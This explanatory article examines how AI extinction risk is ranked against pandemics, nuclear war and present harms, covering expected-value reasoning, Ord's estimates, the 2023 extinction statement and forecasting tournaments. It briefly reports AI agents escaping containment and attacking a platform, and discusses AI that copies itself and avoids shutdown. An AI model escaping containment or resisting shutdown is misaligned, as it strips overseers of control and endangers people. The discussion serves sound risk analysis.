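# Who sets priorities among AI risks: how researchers, funders and governments rank extinction against other catastrophes

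## What is being ranked, and why the order depends on the method

Setting priorities among the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding which of them should have first claim on limited money, staff and political attention, and how they rank against risks unrelated to AI. Philanthropists do this when they divide a budget, companies when they choose what to test a new system for, and governments when they plan for emergencies.

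Researchers, funders and governments weigh four kinds of danger against each other. AI might cause human extinction, most often in scenarios of loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them or reverse the effects. It might cause a disaster that most of humanity survives, for instance if a group used it to build a weapon or shut down a power grid. Other catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, can happen without AI. And AI already does damage through discrimination, fraud, surveillance and false information, which writers on the subject call present harms. These categories overlap. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, counts the worsening of nuclear, pandemic and climate risk among the gravest possible effects of AI, so spending on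 pandemic defence may also give some protection against AI.

People who disagree about the order are often answering different questions. A forecaster can judge which risk is largest without looking at a budget. A funder deciding which risk deserves the next dollar also has to consider what others already spend and whether anyone knows a useful way to spend more. A government must also consider which risks it is obliged to address, and a statute may settle that before anyone compares their sizes. For example, a 2022 US law requires officials to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The study that followed covered supervolcanoes, although Willis and colleagues knew of no credible way to prevent an eruption. A funder would probably have dropped supervolcanoes for that reason.

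### Extinction, existential and catastrophic risk

Extinction risk is the chance that every human being dies. Existential risk is a wider category, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) as anything that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its chance of a good future. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) used nearly the same definition. Under this definition, a worldwide dictatorship that could never fall would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died when it took power, but a war that killed most people would not be one if the survivors rebuilt.

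Parts of the definition are still disputed. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks, among other things, whether the term should refer to a loss of humanity's potential or of the expected value of its future. If a disaster left recovery possible but very unlikely, humanity's potential would, strictly speaking, be intact, but most of the expected value of its future would be gone. Some laws and government studies also use "existential" only for extinction.

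Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm short of extinction, but there is no agreed threshold for how large. A cut-off of one million deaths includes far more events than one of 800 million, so two studies that both report the chance of an "AI catastrophe" can be estimating quite different things.

### Expected harm and the next dollar

The usual measure of a risk's size is its expected harm:

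expected harm = probability of the outcome × size of the harm

Analysts split the two terms further. Bostrom divides size into scope (how many people a disaster affects) and severity (how badly it affects them). *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, uses the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which is common in national security work. Threat covers the actors who might do harm, their intentions and their capabilities, while vulnerability covers the weaknesses that would let them succeed. AI may raise all three at once.

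Expected harm does not show where extra money would do most good. For that, many donors use three tests, which Holden Karnofsky developed around 2013 at the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to the reference entry *ITN framework*. Importance is how large the problem is, neglectedness is how little people spend on it, and tractability is how far extra money would reduce it. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the tests into a formula in 2014, and the careers-advice organisation behind 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* adopted it:

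- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness can have a very large effect on the result. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on fighting factory farming. An extra million dollars would therefore increase spending on global health by about 0.0003%, and spending on fighting factory farming by more than 1%.

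The formula suits problems where each further dollar achieves less than the last, which may not be true of every problem. Its three separate factors add nothing when someone can estimate directly what a given sum would achieve. The result also depends on how broadly people define a problem. 80,000 Hours warns that "malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of the larger field. Similarly, a campaigner could move "AI-assisted bioweapons" above "AI risk" without learning anything new about either. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem ranks above another only when their scores differ by at least four points, which is a hundredfold difference in effectiveness on its scale.

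### A worked example

In an invented example, risk A has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive over the next 30 years, and risk B has a 30% chance of killing 50 million. Over the next five years, the chances are 5% for B and only 0.01% for A, perhaps because A depends on AI systems that nobody has built yet. Spending a billion dollars would remove either 0.5% of A's 30-year risk or 10% of B's.

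| Method | Risk A | Risk B | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths over 30 years | 80 million | 15 million | A |
| Expected deaths over 5 years | 0.8 million | 2.5 million | B |
| Expected deaths averted by the next billion dollars | 0.4 million | 1.5 million | B |

Two officials could accept every figure in the table and still rank the risks in opposite orders if one were planning for a five-year budget and the other for a generation. A is more than five times as large as B over 30 years, but B leads in the last row because nobody in this example yet knows how to reduce A cheaply.

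### Counting people not yet born

All these sums count only people alive now. The case for also counting later generations goes back to a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit held that the step from 99% to 100% was far worse, because it would also prevent all later human history, which could be vastly longer than everything so far.

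Bostrom calculated that if Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, it has room for 10<sup>16</sup> (ten thousand trillion) future lives. By that estimate, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives in expectation. He concluded that anyone acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he called maxipok.

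In the invented example, the billion dollars lowers the chance of A by 0.005 percentage points. Multiplied by 10<sup>16</sup> lives, this gives 500 billion expected lives saved, against 1.5 million for B. A ranks first again, by a factor of more than 300,000, and no plausible correction to the estimates of cost or probability would close that gap.

The main objection here comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, and it accepts that future lives count in full. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, points out that humanity has to survive every later century too. In his simplest model each century of human life has the same value *v*, each carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and the expected value of the future is

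*v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with almost a thousand if the risk stays at 0.1%. So when the risk persists, the higher it is, the less there is to gain from surviving this century.

This removes most of A's enormous lead in the example. If each century holds 8 billion lives and total extinction risk from all sources stays at 20% per century, a humanity that survives this century can expect about five centuries in all, including this one, or 40 billion lives. The billion dollars spent on A now saves an expected 2 million lives, against 1.5 million for B, and a small change in the inputs could reverse that order.

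Thorstad found the same sensitivity in Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's published estimate of the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion biosecurity programme. One of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad added the remaining extinction risks to the calculation. The cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000 if total risk was 20% per century, but hardly changed if it was 1%. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life saved, so the choice between biosecurity and global health depended on the level assumed for the other risks.

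Defenders of Bostrom's conclusion can reply with the "time of perils" idea, that risk is high now but will fall steeply once humanity learns to manage its new technologies. If risk dropped to 0.1% per century after this one, the spending on A in the example would save 400 million lives. Thorstad considers the idea poorly supported. A reply to him, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to call survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. Even a 1% chance of surviving that long would make the spending worth about 5 billion lives. Thorstad's objection therefore does not refute the case for putting extinction first, but it shows that the case depends on a belief about risk in distant centuries, for which nobody has data.

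### An early ranking by one author

The philosopher Toby Ord published one of the best-known rankings in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance that each source would cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years:

| Source | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
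| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 |

Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a writer using the name MichaelA thought even that margin was surprisingly narrow for such a subject. MichaelA also could not tell what the top row covered. Ord wrote mainly about AI systems seizing control, but he also mentioned deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power, without giving separate figures for them. The table deals almost entirely with the size of each risk. It omits neglectedness and tractability, so it can't show how to divide a budget.

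Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, but he saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. One of his few encouraging points about AI was that the leading systems had become language models, which are not inherently agents pursuing goals in the world. That point is less reassuring now, because by May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists was listing autonomous workflows among the ordinary uses of leading systems.

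Ord's order depends on choices that anyone ranking risks has to make. He looks 100 years ahead, which is long enough for technologies that do not yet exist to take the top places. Nuclear war ranks low because his threshold is existential catastrophe, and he knew of no established scientific pathway from a war with present arsenals to human extinction. Willis and colleagues think extinction through ecological damage is possible, and add that such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly. A threshold of 100 million deaths would therefore probably move it well up the list. Ord also counts the lives of future generations. Without them, a disaster that ended humanity would be only slightly worse than one that killed nearly everybody.

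The last choice is who supplies the probabilities. Ord supplied his own, while others have asked forecasters or panels of specialists. Willis and colleagues gave no figure for AI and called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. Bostrom argues that a missing or tiny estimate does not prove safety, because the analysis behind it may be wrong. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of error.

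Experts also start from different views of the technology, and the Federation of American Scientists describes three. People who regard current AI as a mirage worry about fraud, wasted capital and premature use. Those who see a powerful but normal technology expect trouble from brittle systems and from more people gaining dangerous capabilities. Those who expect AI to gain autonomous power fear extreme concentration of power and loss of control. This last group will enter a much higher probability of extinction into the same formula.

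## The 2023 statement that put AI extinction beside pandemics and nuclear war

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called for treating the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Brauner and Chan, doctoral researchers who had helped draft the statement and collect signatures, wrote in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that more than 100 AI professors had signed it.

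### Why the statement was so short

The statement followed several public warnings that spring. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 29 March the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that AI development should stop altogether, and in early May Hinton left Google to warn of the dangers.

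Researchers who shared these fears but opposed a pause could not sign the open letter. The Center for AI Safety wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told *The New York Times* that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. People who disagreed about policy and about how a disaster would happen could accept its one-sentence statement.

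The statement is so broad that it ranks very little. The word "alongside" puts AI extinction in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war but sets no order within the class. The statement gives no probability, time limit or sum of money. Pandemics and nuclear war are only examples, so climate change might belong in the class too. It also compares unlike things, since the AI risk it names is extinction, while the pandemics and nuclear wars could be of any size. In the worked example above, an official who put risk A first and one who put risk B first could both have signed without having to change a budget.

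*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, objects that only global nuclear war has ever posed a real existential risk. It groups AI extinction with the population bomb and peak oil, predicted catastrophes that never came. Ord, by contrast, estimates that AI is a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The failed predictions are weak evidence against extinction from AI, because anyone alive to look back on extinction warnings will find only ones that have not come true.

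### The objection that extinction talk distracts

Most critics focused more on what the statement left out than on nuclear war. Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, replied within days. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called the warnings a ghost story that was hijacking the debate about regulation. Deborah Raji, who audits algorithms, thought the warnings distracted people from problems they could start solving immediately. In October, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, made the most specific claim, which was that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones shifts money and legislative attention.

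Other critics suspected the signatories' motives. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement regulatory interference and suggested that its real target was the European Union's AI Act, then still under negotiation. Brauner and Chan answered that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Motives are also poor evidence of how large a risk is. Company leaders were divided too. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued in 2023 that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from more immediate problems.

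In July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues set out the reasoning at length in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They wrote that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. They argued that AI can do none of these alone as long as people supply its energy, chips and data centres. Before AI could manage without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and every step would be a "checkpoint" where people could intervene.

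Richards and colleagues also argued that if extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero puts it ahead of everything else. They compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of hell makes it rational to believe in God. Societies do not set priorities this way in practice. They spend little on deflecting asteroids, for example, because a strike is so unlikely. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and funding and public attention are also limited, so making AI extinction a global priority would take resources and attention from work on jobs, privacy, cybersecurity and biased decisions, and probably from climate change and pandemics as well. Richards and colleagues wanted some research on extinction to continue, but objected to making it a global priority.

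The checkpoints protect people only if someone notices them in time and is willing to stop. TheWrap reported that in July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of their containment and attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The incident fell far short of an automated economy, but it suggests that people may not notice a checkpoint until a system has passed it.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, which Müller and Spielkamp wrote for the European advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch in 2025, restated the objection. They argued that estimates of extinction risk are falsely precise, because they are personal judgements about something unprecedented rather than observed frequencies. They also thought analysts favour dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could erode democracy and leave states unable to cooperate, and therefore unable to deal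 with existential threats. Müller and Spielkamp considered this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but it receives far less attention.

They added that extinction is a convenient worry for a company, because its profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it does not. The company can also point to its safety research and avoid questions about harm to its users. As evidence of political influence, they noted that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, ran a fellowship that placed Max Katz with US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows that the funder had access, but not that the Senate dropped any present harm from its agenda.

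*Are AI existential risks real*, a Brookings commentary from July 2025, reached the same ranking for a different reason. It accepted that a superintelligent system with badly specified goals could be extremely dangerous, but considered such systems remote. It argued that progress from larger training runs had hit a wall, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as a human technician. Since resources were scarce and there was plenty of time, it concluded that urgent harms should come first.

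In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, was happening faster than the company had expected. The Brookings commentary ranked extinction risk lower because it seemed distant. That premise is now out of date, so the same reasoning supports ranking the risk higher.

### The signatories' reply

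Brauner and Chan replied that present harms and extinction risk share causes. One is that developers do not know how to build systems that reliably do what they intend. For example, a US health system used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the algorithm measured need by past spending. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan think the same basic failure in a far more powerful system could lead to extinction.

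The other shared cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency. It then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to lead companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI.

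They proposed four remedies that would serve both agendas:

- public oversight of computing power and data
- independent audits of AI companies
- human control of critical decisions
- a shift of money from making systems smarter to making them safer and studying their effects on society

In the last of these, the money would come out of spending on developing more capable AI, so neither kind of safety work would have to lose funding.

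The argument works best for measures such as audits, which can uncover both a biased algorithm and a system that evades human control. But auditors still have to decide what to look for first, and some measures help one cause but hurt the other. Richards and colleagues gave the example of limits on the open release of AI models, which might keep dangerous systems out of circulation but could also make it harder for outsiders to examine models and for small companies to compete with large ones. Brauner and Chan themselves accepted that work on the two problems sometimes differs.

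### Testing the distraction claim

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the question of whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms. Their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in April 2025, reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

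The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In general, they were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk.

This is good evidence that stories about extinction don't make discrimination or fraud seem trivial by comparison, but it cannot settle the argument about scarce resources. People can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, whereas a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for the rest. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read some headlines, not the effect of months of news coverage on officials or donors.

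An AI governance analyst, whose work was closer to extinction risk than to present harms, had looked for such effects in late 2023. There was little support for the distraction claim in the main US policy of that year. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, elections and workers' rights. The best evidence for the claim came from the British AI summit in November, where three of the four discussions of risk concerned extreme dangers.

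Donors also kept funding work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, roughly four times as much per year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. That November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work, without a timetable. But grants take months to arrange, so a slower shift in funding might not appear in these figures.

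The analyst also used Google search data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms:

| Estimated effect | Number | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 2 | the Algorithmic Justice League; the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic |
| Decrease | 2 | copyright; AI ethics |
| No clear effect | 10 | including algorithmic bias and lethal autonomous weapons |

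The largest decrease was in searches about copyright, which fell by about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of usual variation) when searches about existential risk rose by one. The analyst adjusted for general interest in AI and assumed that nothing else affected both kinds of search, but admitted that this assumption was unrealistic. Well-known critics of extinction talk also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the surge of coverage as before it.

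The boom in AI interest after ChatGPT's release weakens all this evidence from 2023. Work on present harms could have gained money and attention but still received less than it would have without the extinction warnings. The data rule out a collapse in support for that work, but not a smaller loss. Müller and Spielkamp's complaint that extinction research receives "outsized resources" could also be true even if that research took nothing from work on present harms such as algorithmic bias, for example if donors moved money to AI safety from malaria.

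### The warnings of September 2026

The dispute reached a much larger public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September (Hajdari, 2026). He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely believe their technology could kill everyone before the decade ends. His post had over 110 million views the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and more than 150 million a day later (Forlini, 2026). According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he did not regard existing systems as an immediate threat to civilisation but was worried about where they were heading.

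Coxon anticipated the charge of hype, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in posts that The Washington Times (2026) quoted. He added that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. If so, companies were playing down the danger, which makes it less likely that they spread extinction fears to promote their products. The timing was awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* includes a demand that the company delay the sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

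Other researchers backed him, but they were not all describing the same outcome. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, while calling the risk from present models low. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected a gradual and manageable transition, now saw a "meaningful risk" that people would very soon permanently lose control of AI. He added that "most people could die", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), which would be an unprecedented catastrophe but not extinction. Axios reported odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher for an AI "catastrophe", a word that can cover both outcomes, so those figures are not directly comparable with Hubinger's.

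Hubinger's figure is also a reason to reject the comparison with Pascal's wager. A 10% chance of losing all 8 billion people now alive is an expected loss of 800 million lives, without assuming infinite stakes or counting future generations. Anyone who accepts the estimate has to rank AI extinction near the top on expected deaths alone. Müller and Spielkamp's objection still applies, since the 10% is one person's judgement about an unprecedented event.

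Politicians quickly split over the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders called on senators to meet about it. The week before Coxon resigned, he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI superintelligence and halt work on advanced models until a federal regulator set safety rules. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their models down. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*), and the Pentagon rejected the warning.

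The sceptical replies revived the arguments of 2023. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that blind belief in the extinction story would cause people to miss real risks, such as economic and social upheaval. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, questioned who stood to gain from the alarm. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, used a pandemic as an example of overreaction, whereas the 2023 signatories had cited pandemics to show how seriously AI risk should be taken. Brookings also returned to the subject, asking its scholars in *Is the AI existential threat real* whether the threat was real and whether regulation could prevent it. A Brookings podcast that month, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), discussed whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats.

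Forlini complained instead that Coxon had not told people what to do. The 2023 statement had left out remedies so that more people would sign, but by September 2026 Congress had to choose between specific bills. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, found no mandatory national rules for AI companies, only a voluntary arrangement that could give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the proposed ban a "profound mistake", arguing that China would carry on and the danger would remain. If that is right, the ban could be a poor use of political effort even if extinction is the largest risk from AI.

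## The forecasting tournaments that compared experts with superforecasters

Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was one person's judgement. Four years earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 169 people for similar judgements in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other dangers. The institute offered participants money to persuade one another and recorded their final forecasts.

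The participants were 89 superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts, who specialised either in one of these risks or in existential risk in general. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, helped recruit the superforecasters. The institute found experts through advertisements, university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk.

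### How the tournament worked

The tournament had four stages. Participants first worked alone, giving probabilities and writing down their reasons, then joined teams to discuss the forecasts. According to Williams, each team wrote a "wiki" with the strongest argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower figures, and the main points of disagreement. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

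The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today. It defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, so an event could leave a few thousand survivors and still count as extinction.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions that ran past 2030. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Someone who put the probability of AI extinction at 10% could still score well by correctly predicting a median of 0.4% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. Reciprocal scoring was part of an approach that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for questions with no timely answer. The institute also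 gave prizes for good written arguments.

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for judging what other forecasters think, which may have little to do with predicting events. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, but Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that they did so by better predicting one another's forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. High scorers in both groups also gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the best-scoring fifth (only five people) had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, against 3% for AI experts as a whole.

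### Whether the two groups rank the risks differently

These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Source | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: domain experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
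| All sources | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The AI figures come from Hadshar, the nuclear figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the pathogen figures from Williams, and the totals from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. People sometimes confuse the totals with the AI figures. For example, in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director recalled the AI extinction medians as 6% and 1%.

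The two groups disagreed much more about how likely extinction was than about which risks were most likely to cause it. Both ranked AI first, at about five times the risk from nuclear weapons. (Toby Ord's ratio was a hundred, for the broader category of existential catastrophe.) The experts ranked engineered pathogens above nuclear weapons and the superforecasters ranked them below, but only seven biology experts answered the question about pathogens. Williams writes that every group considered biological risk the least likely of the three to cause extinction, which does not fit the domain experts' medians.

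The top-ranked risk for catastrophe differed between superforecasters and experts. Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, while the AI experts' probability for an AI catastrophe was 1.5 times the nuclear experts' probability for a nuclear one. A government planning for the deaths of 800 million people would therefore start with a different risk depending on which group it consulted.

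The expert columns also combine answers from different groups. About 30 AI experts judged AI, 13 nuclear experts judged nuclear weapons, and seven biology experts judged pathogens. Specialists may overrate the danger they study, and AI specialists may do so more than the others. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey without team discussion, because the institute's funders feared a debate about deadly pathogens would give someone dangerous ideas.

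General pessimism seems to explain part of the gap between the groups. Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. The groups differed most on AI in percentage points, but the largest ratio between their forecasts was for extinction from engineered pathogens, where the experts' median was a hundred times the superforecasters'.

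By a rough calculation, the superforecasters' figures imply similar numbers of expected deaths from AI and nuclear weapons by 2100. If extinction kills 8 billion people and any smaller catastrophe kills the minimum of 800 million, AI accounts for about 44 million expected deaths and nuclear weapons for about 37 million. If the smaller catastrophes kill twice the minimum, nuclear weapons account for about 69 million and AI for about 58 million. With the domain experts' medians, AI ranks first in both cases.

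The institute also asked participants to divide resources among the risks, a choice that depends on neglectedness and tractability as well as size. They allocated an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophe. Both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk after the tournament. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even though they thought it deserved less than nuclear risk in total. The two groups therefore largely agreed about where extra money should go, although their estimates of AI extinction risk differed eightfold.

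The forecasters also estimated how many more people will be born, which bears on how much future generations should count. According to Williams, the superforecasters' median was 500 billion and the experts' was 135 billion. Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives is 20,000 times the superforecasters' figure. If 500 billion replaces Bostrom's number in the worked example above, the billion dollars spent on risk A saves an expected 25 million future lives, compared with 1.5 million for B. A's lead falls from a factor of more than 300,000 to about 17. However, an expected-value calculation needs the average, which could be much higher than the median because the superforecasters' range reached 100 trillion.

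### Why months of argument changed so few minds

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active. Scott Alexander suspected in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and had too little time to absorb them. Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects.

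To test whether better discussion would help, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that it brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so their medians do not represent any wider group. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

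Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on the importance of AI and questioned specialists in AI risk. Pairs from opposite sides met by video every two weeks, and each person had to summarise the other's view. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Two months later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the public and political reaction to GPT-4.

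Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining disagreement, since both sides could describe each other's arguments well by the end. Defenders of Alexander's view could still argue that the two sides needed more time, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that there was no evidence that even 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

The definition of catastrophe did not explain the gap either. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so the sceptics' low forecasts might have reflected a belief that some people would always survive and rebuild. But when forecasters were asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

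Participants then searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. In one illustration, a concerned person starts with an estimate of 25%. A reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening and would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If it did not happen, the estimate would rise to 29.7%. The probability-weighted average is still 25%, but the person's estimate changes either way. The researchers rated each crux by how much it would change people's estimates on average, weighting each answer by its probability.

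The researchers and participants came up with about 250 questions. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the risk estimates of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A positive finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate tenfold, to about 1%, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding. The July 2026 incident, in which agents running on OpenAI's models escaped containment, resembles part of what the question describes, but METR would also have to find that a system could sustain and copy itself.

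The two sides agreed more about what will happen than about when. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a severe fall in wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

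The groups' dates differed because they started from different assumptions. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the observation that humans, a more intelligent species, had driven many large mammals extinct when they arrived. No event before 2030 is likely to settle which starting point is the better guide.

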